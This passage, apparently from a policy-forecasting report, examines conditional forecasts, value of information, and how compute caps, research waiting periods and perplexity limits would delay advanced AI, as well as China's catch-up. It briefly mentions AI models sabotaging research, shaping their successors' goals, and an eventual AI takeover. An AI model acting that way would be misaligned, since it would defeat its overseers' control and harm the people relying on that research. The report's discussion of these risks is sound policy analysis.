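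Asking just before the decision is more practical. Forecasters would by then know about most of the incidents that led to a signing. Since nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson suggests a new market before each possible decision date, with waiting as a third option. Intelligence agencies might still know about secret projects that forecasters don't. And a forecast made just before a treaty is signed comes too late for a charity or a ministry that has to plan years ahead.

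Forecasters can also condition on the common cause, which they could do today. They would give four forecasts instead of two: the chance of S with and without the treaty if AI progress is fast up to the end of 2027, and the same two if it is slow. Somebody then averages the two forecasts with the treaty, and separately the two without it, using the overall chance of fast progress rather than its chance in worlds that have a treaty. In the example, this gives the correct 60% and 35%.

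It is hard to choose what to condition on. Forecasters need to include everything that affects both the treaty and S, such as political will, and leave out anything the treaty changes. If they held constant the amount of compute used in 2029, a treaty that works by limiting compute would seem to have no effect. Dynomight dislikes this remedy because a complete list of variables is usually hard to make and sometimes impossible. Even so, conditioning on two or three well-chosen variables would probably remove much of the bias from a forecast that currently conditions on none.

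The last option is to ask forecasters for the policy's effect directly. A panel might compare what happens if a treaty passes with what happens if it fails, supposing that the result depends only on whether one senator is ill on the day of the vote, and that the pace of AI and the political mood are the same either way. Forecasters can answer such a question, but a market can't pay out on it because nobody will observe both outcomes. For a one-off treaty, the best approach is probably to ask a panel this question separately for fast and slow AI progress, then again shortly before the decision.

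### Scoring, and conditional trees

A conditional forecast goes untested if its condition fails, and one about a one-off treaty can be tested at most once. A worse problem is that forecasters who disagree about the treaty's effect can publish the same probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both publish 50% without a policy and 47.5% with it. The first accepts the example of fast and slow progress, in which the policy cuts the chance of S by 25 points. The second believes that the policy cuts it by 2.5 points and that its adoption has nothing to do with the pace of AI. They will get the same score whatever happens, so no track record on these two questions could show which of them is right about the policy's effect.

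Conditional forecasts are still useful for finding out which events would change people's minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed to find them. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change the estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. An event could be conditional on an earlier one, which gives the tree its branches. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

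The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which is high when an event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, had 6.34% of the maximum possible value. A question about compute restrictions from an existing forecasting platform had 0.13%. On average, questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions from the platforms. The exact scores don't deserve much weight, because they come from only eight people making quick judgements about very small probabilities.

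It would be easy to conclude from the 0.13% that compute restrictions would make little difference to the risk. But value of information measures what people would learn from an event, which can be very different from what the event would cause. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as:

VOI = H(p) − *q* × H(p₁) − (1 − *q*) × H(p₀)

Here *p* is the current forecast, *q* is the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts if the event happens and if it doesn't. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when an outcome is certain and reaches one bit at 50%.

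In the example, the overall chance of S is 49%. Learning whether governments have adopted the policy would barely change that forecast, so it provides only about 0.0004 bits of information. Learning whether progress is fast would move the forecast to 72% or 26%, which provides about 0.16 bits. The second question is over 300 times as informative, even though imposing the policy would cut the chance of S by 25 percentage points. Conditional trees are therefore useful for choosing which developments to watch, but they are a poor guide to which policies to adopt.

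Conditional forecasts are also a way to compare how people think. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes one method, which is to ask forecasters many conditional questions about the same outcome and see which events matter most to each forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Somebody who disagrees with a colleague's tree of conditional forecasts can keep its structure and change the probabilities. Scoring the trees will take much longer, because several of the best questions are in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series with an end date of 1 July 2100.

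Dai and colleagues found a way to deal with the branch that is never observed, but it needs many questions. They asked eight AI models to propose intermediate questions that would be informative about 293 prediction markets. When a question was answered, they compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer with its average in the 24 hours after. Nobody can observe how the price would have moved after the opposite answer, but over hundreds of questions the average movement gives an unbiased estimate of the value of information. The best models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did only slightly better than a baseline that picked moments at random. Newer models have since surpassed these, and scores were closely correlated with general ability. This approach can show who tends to ask good questions, but it can't test a forecast about one particular treaty.

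### Can AI make conditional forecasts?

According to Alexander, AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions by November 2026. Specialised systems from start-ups led, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind. Several of the start-ups already offered conditional forecasts. AI forecasts involve no bets to refund when the condition fails, and an AI can answer thousands of questions at little cost.

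It's less clear how good the answers are. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because it didn't fully grasp what a conditional was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected results from a new benchmark within months.

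Those experts were unenthusiastic about simply telling an AI to answer the causal question instead of the conditional one. They preferred having it condition on common causes, using more variables than people can manage. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel to work through but would only somewhat increase the cost of using an AI. At least one company already does something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. Using more variables also doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones, and an AI could easily include several that the treaty itself would change.

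The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can replay a game many times to see the full range of outcomes, or load a saved game, change exactly one thing and compare what happens with and without the change. Forecasting a game is much easier than forecasting the world, but Alexander thinks the gap in skill between ordinary, conditional and causal questions might be similar in both.

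Human and AI forecasters have also done unusually badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. An AI that handled conditionals perfectly could still start from a poor estimate of how fast AI is advancing.

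### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on such probabilities. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), is about forecasts of human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a well-tested theory, or a good record. There are no past events like extinction from AI, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics of asteroids. A good record doesn't help either, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate very small risks. Telling a perfect forecaster apart from one who never goes below 1% would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

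The estimates also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom based on guesses that reasonable people can reject.

One could reply that a decision depends only on the difference between the probabilities with and without the policy. If one person thinks a treaty would cut the chance of superintelligence from 60% to 35%, and another thinks it would cut it from 80% to 55%, they have the same reason to sign, because both expect a 25-point reduction. An error that shifts both probabilities by the same amount doesn't change that difference.

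This works only if the errors are of that kind. When risks are small, people more often agree about the proportion by which a policy would reduce them. If everybody agrees that a policy would halve the risk of extinction, the median expert expects it to cut the risk from 3% to 1.5%, and the median superforecaster from 0.38% to 0.19%. Their estimates of the benefit, in percentage points, therefore differ by the same factor as their estimates of the risk. The two could still agree that halving the risk is better than cutting it by a tenth, and could choose between policies of equal cost, but they might not agree that either policy was worth paying for. The reply also depends on using the difference the policy would cause. A government that compared 50% with 47.5% in the example would miss nine-tenths of the effect.

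The objection applies less to forecasts of superintelligence than to forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast clearly defined AI milestones, where a good record on earlier milestones is some evidence of skill. Some policy effects are also easy to explain to the public, such as the delay from a mandatory month of testing. But the objection seems largely right about forecasts of an unprecedented treaty's effect, which have neither a track record nor a simple mechanism to support them.

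However, Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think these would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about what a policy would do. One reader of the essay pointed out that it's hard to be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked that such policies also do some good if the risk is high. A treaty can be tested in the same way. If it would be worth signing even with an effect of only five points, governments don't need a precise forecast, but if it would need an effect of 25 points, the case for it depends on a number that nobody can check.

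## How much delay would limits on AI research and computing power cause?

Estimates of the delay from limits under debate in the United States in late 2026 range from a few days to about a year. The largest estimate is for a cap on the share of compute that companies may spend on making AI more capable. Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help with AI research would delay TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. Almost all of these figures come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they share its assumptions about what drives progress.

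### What a limit takes away

AI companies improve their models by training them with more compute and by finding better algorithms. Finding better algorithms requires researchers to think of improvements and write the code to test them, and compute to run the tests. AI is doing more and more of the researchers' work. Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a policy can slow progress only by reducing the research work or compute that goes into AI, or by making companies use them less efficiently, for instance by ruling out models that reason in a form people can't read.

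The size of the delay depends on how well one input can replace another. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling both research labour and compute doubles the speed of progress, while doubling compute alone raises it by only 37%. If a rule cuts a company's research compute to a quarter without changing its labour, progress continues at 54% of its former speed, because 0.25^0.45 ≈ 0.54. The company could make up the loss with about three times as much research labour, which AI might supply fairly soon.

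AI systems that do research need compute to run. Once they do nearly all the research, cutting compute to a quarter also cuts research labour to about a quarter, and progress slows to 25% of its former speed. The same limit therefore slows a highly automated company more than one that still depends on human researchers.

If the speed stays constant after it drops, the delay is the remaining time multiplied by (old speed ÷ new speed − 1). For a milestone 12 months away, a drop to 54% of the old speed adds about 10 months, and a drop to 25% adds 36 months. For a milestone five years away, the drop to 54% adds more than four years. This formula overstates the longer delays because companies keep buying chips, but it shows why the same limit causes a longer delay if it starts early.

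The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed. Since August 2026, it has also taken into account that a better algorithm makes no difference until a company trains a model with it. Lifland and colleagues found that this change reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff.

### Capping compute for research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes several possible rules. The simplest is a pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Even then, companies could generate training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

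A more lasting rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% could go to making AI more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share for capabilities is 10%.

The safety research has to be public because a regulator would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities research. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that companies could misuse all of it and do little harm, and raise it once the arrangement was working. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, a friendly customer could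 do their research for them.

The group modelled this rule as taking effect when an automated coder arrives, and found that most of the extra time would come at fairly low levels of capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the first half of the remaining progress would take ten months and the second half, with better AI doing the research, only two. A rule that makes progress take three times as long would add 20 months to the first half and four to the second. The group considers this a real weakness because extra time is most useful in the later stages, when the risks are greatest and AI can do more of the safety research.

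In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler cap that would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without the cap uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. These figures are illustrative, and a company that already used less compute for research would have less to cut.

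A percentage cap also permits more research compute as companies add chips. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the AI Futures Project's model, assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute would regain its previous amount of research compute in about 17 months. A delay of roughly a year therefore seems plausible, since the company would still make some progress in the meantime.

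The estimate also depends on what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and the compute used by AI agents doing that work. A narrower definition would let companies relabel much of their research. In the longer web version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could limit the error in a company's reported figures to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reported.

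### Letting only older models do research

Another of the August proposals would limit research labour by allowing only AI models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. The AI Futures Project forecasts that this rule would allow faster progress than the compute minimums at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher levels.

The reason is that the progress companies make in nine months can increase. If research is 1.5 times as fast with the newest model as with people alone, and 1.4 times as fast with a nine-month-old model, the rule slows research by about 7%. Later, the newest model might speed research up tenfold and the older one twofold, so the rule would slow it by 80%. The rule also limits how often AI can improve the AI that does the research, because each generation can contribute to the next only after nine months.

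The rule has an unusual political advantage because people who doubt that AI will ever greatly accelerate research can support it. If they are right, it will have very little downside. It would also delay when a model could sabotage the research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would usually get new models before the company's own researchers could use them.

But an auditor would have to decide which uses of AI count as research, which could be hard when the same model writes both customer software and training code.

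The group has not settled on one rule. In a November comparison, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as the older-model rule, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, since the cap slows progress at once and the older-model rule has more effect later. They think the choice is close enough that advocates should push for whichever is politically easier.

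### Compute or ideas

Researchers disagree about whether experiments or ideas hold back AI progress, and the answer changes the expected delay enormously. The formula can represent each view by giving compute a different weight. The first and last weights below are invented, and the calculation holds labour constant:

| What limits progress | Weight on compute | Speed with a quarter of the compute | Delay to a milestone 12 months away |
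|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ideas | 0.10 | 87% | About 2 months |
| Both | 0.45 | 54% | About 10 months |
| Compute alone | 1.00 | 25% | 36 months |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the paper's model, new algorithms come from experiments, and the number of experiments depends on compute. Because compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

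If horizons double every seven months, six doublings take three and a half years, but they would take seven if compute grew half as fast. Slower growth would cause a much longer delay than a one-off cut because it keeps holding research back, whereas a company under a percentage cap eventually regains what it lost.

The model assumes that AI can't greatly accelerate progress by supplying research labour on a fixed stock of chips, so it leaves out the possibility that matters most here. The paper concedes that this assumption is contestable. The steady trends don't show whether it is correct, because companies were also hiring more researchers in those years.

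Tadepalli makes a more recent argument that compute matters. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute, because their extra ideas would otherwise have to wait for it. Once Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. That strengthens the case for limiting research compute, though it relies on an inference about Anthropic's incentives.

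The research organisation Forethought, however, has argued that AI could set off a "software intelligence explosion", advancing from human level to superintelligence within months or a few years without more hardware. Its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats a shortage of compute as the best objection to this, but concludes that the shortage may not slow progress much until the late stages. If so, freezing the supply of chips might delay superintelligence only slightly.

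In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who also thinks that much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. This is weaker evidence that ideas matter more than compute than it may seem, because companies usually have to run experiments to find the efficiencies, and those experiments use compute.

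ronbodkin suggests a different bottleneck, the judgement to tell whether a result that looks good on a test will be useful in practice. This is hard to teach an AI because nobody can check the answer quickly. If the skill improves at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes for research taste in general, the model predicts TED-AI in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date is February 2029. The 20-month difference is longer than the delay from any of the American rules with a published estimate, so a forecaster's view of research can matter more than the choice of policy.

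The disagreement about ideas matters less for the 15% cap than the table suggests. The cap covers the compute that runs AI researchers as well as their experiments, so it also reduces the supply of AI-generated ideas. A limit only on the size of training runs would leave those researchers free to look for ways around it. The older-model rule weakens AI labour, so it would achieve little if compute were already the bottleneck, which is the assumption that a limit on experiments depends on. Someone unsure which input matters more therefore has a good reason to prefer a combination of the two.

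### Waiting periods and a late training run

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that American legislation include a shorter version of the older-model rule. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Meanwhile, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, a period that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

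A 60-day wait for each new model sets research back by less than 60 days, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the company spends 60 days on work that would have taken 50, and so loses ten days. If the new model would double the speed, the company loses 30 days. The losses add up over successive models, and grow if new models arrive so quickly that the newest permitted one is several generations behind.

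In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated a 126-day delay for superintelligence itself. The estimates agree well, but both used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is more a check on the calculation than independent support.

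| Limit | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
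| 14-day wait | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

In the figures for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps. The 14-day figures are based on the wait staying in force throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic calls the wait an experiment.

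The last row concerns Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", and it may well be for the company's business. But pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is only part of the work. Anthropic's researchers continued with the rest, and the run can use whatever they have found by the time it starts. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, though the true figure is probably still far below six weeks.

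If a forecast spreads TED-AI's arrival evenly over 48 months, a one-year delay lowers the chance of arrival by a given date by 25 percentage points, a four-month delay by about eight, and Anthropic's two-week wait by about two. Only the 15% cap clearly reaches the one-year threshold that the Swift Centre's panel gave a 19% chance.

### Limits on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist recommends basing limits on what a model can do rather than on what goes into making it (Pachocki, 2026). The limits would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words or word fragments, so a lower score means better prediction. Companies would agree on a series of limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor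 their models well enough.

Such a limit could cause a long delay or none. If companies learned to monitor their models before reaching the limit, they would carry on as usual. If they never learned to, the limit would stay in place indefinitely, but it would restrict only perplexity.

Models could keep improving in other ways under a limit on perplexity. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that perplexity is an excellent research tool and publishes the company's own figures. But perplexity is measured after pretraining, so it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could move its compute to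 that stage.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. It uses reasoning models that anybody can download and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, 12 months of progress would take about 23 months (range: 16 to 34) under a limit that was already binding.

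Ivanov treats the halving as the most a limit could achieve, and doesn't assume that the past trend will hold. That trend comes from years when developers could improve both stages of training. If a limit blocked pretraining, they would put far more money and compute into the other stage, and progress there would probably speed up.

### Testing and reporting duties

A test delays development only if developers have to wait for the result or a bad result can stop development. Amodei would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. These requirements need not delay superintelligence. Another of his principles could, because it would let the government block a model's training, internal use or public release if the model posed an unacceptable risk.

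Suppose that companies will train five more generations of models before superintelligence, and that each has a 10% chance of failing a test, which would halt development for six months. The expected delay is three months:

5 × 0.10 × 6 = 3

The chance of no delay at all is 59% (0.90^5 ≈ 0.59), so the average is a poor guide to what would happen. Both figures depend on how strict the tests are.

It is hard to decide in advance how strict the rules should be because nobody can reliably measure the risk. In August, the AI Futures Project's best guess at an ideal system was a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. Companies could go faster when they had good evidence of safety. But they would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.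 By December, Lifland preferred compute caps to blocking models that lacked adequate safeguards, but agreed that governments should have the power to block such models.

Reporting requirements work more indirectly. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the figures. Almost any limit, including a waiting period, needs these checks because a company could otherwise use the forbidden model on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, initially as part of the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law.

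In an unconditional forecast, such a duty matters mostly because it affects the chance of a later slowdown. It makes a cap quicker to impose and harder to evade, though it doesn't slow research itself. It could also let a company prove to its competitors that it had slowed down, which might encourage them to do the same.

### The case against slowing down

Every month of delay also postpones the benefits of more advanced AI. In an August 2026 report, the think tank IFP says these include faster economic growth and new cures for diseases, and that a decision to slow down shouldn't be taken lightly. The Trump administration has opposed binding limits, and AI companies have complained of overregulation.

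Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Forethought's Avi Parrack doubts that the United States would lose much speed, given its much larger stock of AI chips. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of progress, but complains that nobody has worked out what this means, so governments may hastily adopt a badly designed version.

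Another objection is that there may be no acceleration to slow. In August, IFP found limited evidence that automating research had sped up AI progress in general, and noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent increase. METR's November report on Anthropic has weakened this objection considerably.

IFP proposes preparing now and slowing down only if research automation crosses a dangerous threshold. Companies would then move compute and staff from the riskiest research to customers, new applications and safety. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, signed the employees' letter on pacing. In a post quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he says most signatories he knows want something similar, a temporary slowdown to a rate still well above the current one. Such a slowdown would not change a forecast that extends the current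 trend, because progress would still be faster than that trend.

Other critics object that the limits bring some of the drawbacks of delay without improving safety enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Larsen and Dean themselves think the year of delay from a 15% cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They value it mainly as time to arrange something more durable, so the case for the cap depends heavily on whether governments would use that time.

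The economist Li Gan questions whether safety requires delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, shifting compute from customers to safety research doesn't change the dates of AI milestones. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, this shift lowers the chance to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

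This result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to reserve 70% of compute for customers. But it assumes that more compute reliably produces more knowledge about safety. If safety research depends more on years of human thought, or if governments need the time to prepare, moving compute away from customers will achieve much less than Gan estimates. If Gan is right, a government could greatly reduce the risk from superintelligence without changing the forecast of when it will arrive.

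## Would a slowdown in the United States be cancelled by progress in China?

Progress in China would probably cancel only part of the delay from an American slowdown, and only if the slowdown lasted longer than China needs to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take China about a year if American companies stopped completely. A shorter or milder slowdown would delay superintelligence by nearly its full length, because American companies would still build it first.

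### The earlier of two dates

The case for cancellation starts from the fact that superintelligence arrives when the first developer anywhere builds it. An American rule binds only developers in the United States. Everybody else carries on, so the rule can delay superintelligence only until the next country builds it. In practice that country is China, which *America First*, a blog post on whether the United States could slow AI alone, calls the only other country with a serious AI sector. As a formula:

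world arrival date = the earlier of the American date and the Chinese date

Suppose American companies would build superintelligence in 24 months and Chinese companies in 30. If a rule delays the American companies by four months, superintelligence first arrives in month 28. If the rule delays them by two years, it arrives in month 30, because the Chinese companies build it first. The rule therefore delays the arrival of superintelligence by the length of the American delay or the gap between the two countries, whichever is shorter.

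Nobody knows exactly how far China is behind the United States, and this uncertainty lowers the expected delay from an American slowdown. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be two months or ten, an average of six. A six-month American slowdown would then delay superintelligence by two months in the first case and six in the second, or four on average. If the gap were certain to be six months, the same slowdown would delay it by six.

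### How China keeps up

These answers hold only if the Chinese date stays the same when the United States slows down. That is doubtful, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones. They use algorithms that American researchers discovered and "distil" American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the raw American lead at four to eight months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The two figures measure different things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position). People usually quote the backward-looking gap, but the forward-looking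 gap matters more for a slowdown. It is also harder to estimate, since it depends on the follower's future compute and talent.

Taken together, the group's figures imply that Chinese companies working alone would need 12 months for progress that took American companies four to eight. Their speed would be between a third and two-thirds of the American speed. An invented example shows how much this matters. Superintelligence needs another 24 months of work at the present American speed, and China is six months behind:

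| What American companies do | World arrival if China keeps full speed alone | World arrival if China drops to half speed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Halt until China draws level, then resume | Month 30 | Month 36 |
| Halt for good | Month 30 | Month 60 |

In the bottom right-hand corner, China has 30 months of work left and does it at half speed, so it finishes in month 60. That is surely too late, because China would add chips in the meantime and AI would take over more of the research. But the example shows that "about a year" is how long the United States could pause without being overtaken. If the United States never resumed, the world might wait a good deal longer for superintelligence.

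How much Chinese companies depend on American ones is disputed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: find better algorithms and data than its rivals, replicate their innovations, or use their models, for example to generate training data. Only the first gives such a developer a real chance of overtaking its rivals. The other two mainly help it catch up, and if the leaders stopped, it would eventually have nothing new to replicate or use.

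In July 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so its word alone isn't enough to establish the claim.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released that same week, is the best evidence on the other side. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anybody can download it. The Information reported that it topped a leading coding leaderboard, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The head of Arena, which runs the leaderboard, thought this challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by distillation. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, credited a small, extremely talented team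 whose research made up for much of its shortage of compute, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, published a rough breakdown of how much various factors contributed to Kimi K3. *America First* infers from it that slowing American models would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too, but says it is unclear how confident Leech would be in the estimates and calls the whole argument speculation. It proposes measuring what proportion of each new foreign model's abilities comes from public American models, which would be especially useful to forecasters. If the proportion were close to zero, the simple formula would be about right. If it were high, an American slowdown would be close to a global one for as long as China was behind.

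Even restricting only the release of American models might slow China, because Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't use. American companies could continue their internal research, so their lead would widen.

Comparisons between released models can also mislead, because they miss any lead in unreleased models, such as the one Anthropic had with Mythos in the spring of 2026. If Anthropic has sped up as much as METR estimated in November, the American lead may have grown since the AI Futures Project's August estimate.

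### Nine times the compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues for focusing on the United States' advantage in compute, where it leads China by about nine to one, rather than on its smaller advantage of a few months in models.

Such a ratio can be expressed as time. If a country's compute triples every year, it takes two years to grow ninefold, so a country with a ninth of the compute is two years behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) similarly put a tenfold compute advantage at one to two years. The models are only months apart, which suggests that Chinese companies make up the rest of the gap by copying, by skill, or both.

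A single leading American company has a smaller advantage, about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that when the two companies' models are equally capable, this makes the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double progress. The American company could then use part of that advantage for safety and security and still match its rival.

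One can test this against Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on capabilities research. If a Chinese rival still spent 64% of its compute on research, like the uncapped company in their example, an American company with 3.5 times the rival's compute would have about 82% as much research compute:

3.5 × 15/64 ≈ 0.82

Its research would go about 90% as fast by Parrack's conversion. It would lose roughly one month of its lead every ten months, so a six-month lead could last for years. Copying would shorten that time considerably, but even a strict cap seems to have a very different effect from a halt.

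Parrack also thinks the United States would be reasonably safe if the models drew level, because it could run far more copies. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over to run AI workers and defences:

(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

This claim is about power and doesn't bear on when superintelligence arrives. But it makes a government more likely to accept a long slowdown, since losing the lead in models would no longer mean losing everything.

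Parrack considers the objection that the American advantage would be smaller if China pooled its compute and American companies didn't. If four American companies split the nine units equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. American antitrust law could make pooling difficult.

Theft is a more immediate problem. Neither compute nor careful timing protects a lead if a rival can steal the finished model, and Parrack considers the companies' current security inadequate against a foreign state. The AI Futures Project concludes that slowing down could enlarge the American lead in superhuman AI. If the United States races to build it with poor security, China may get the same AI almost at once, but if the United States takes another year and secures its data centres, it might have a lead of several months.

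### Three conclusions from the same lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up the American lead. But he also accepts the catch-up argument. According to Bauschard's (2026) summary in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them and eventually dominate them militarily.

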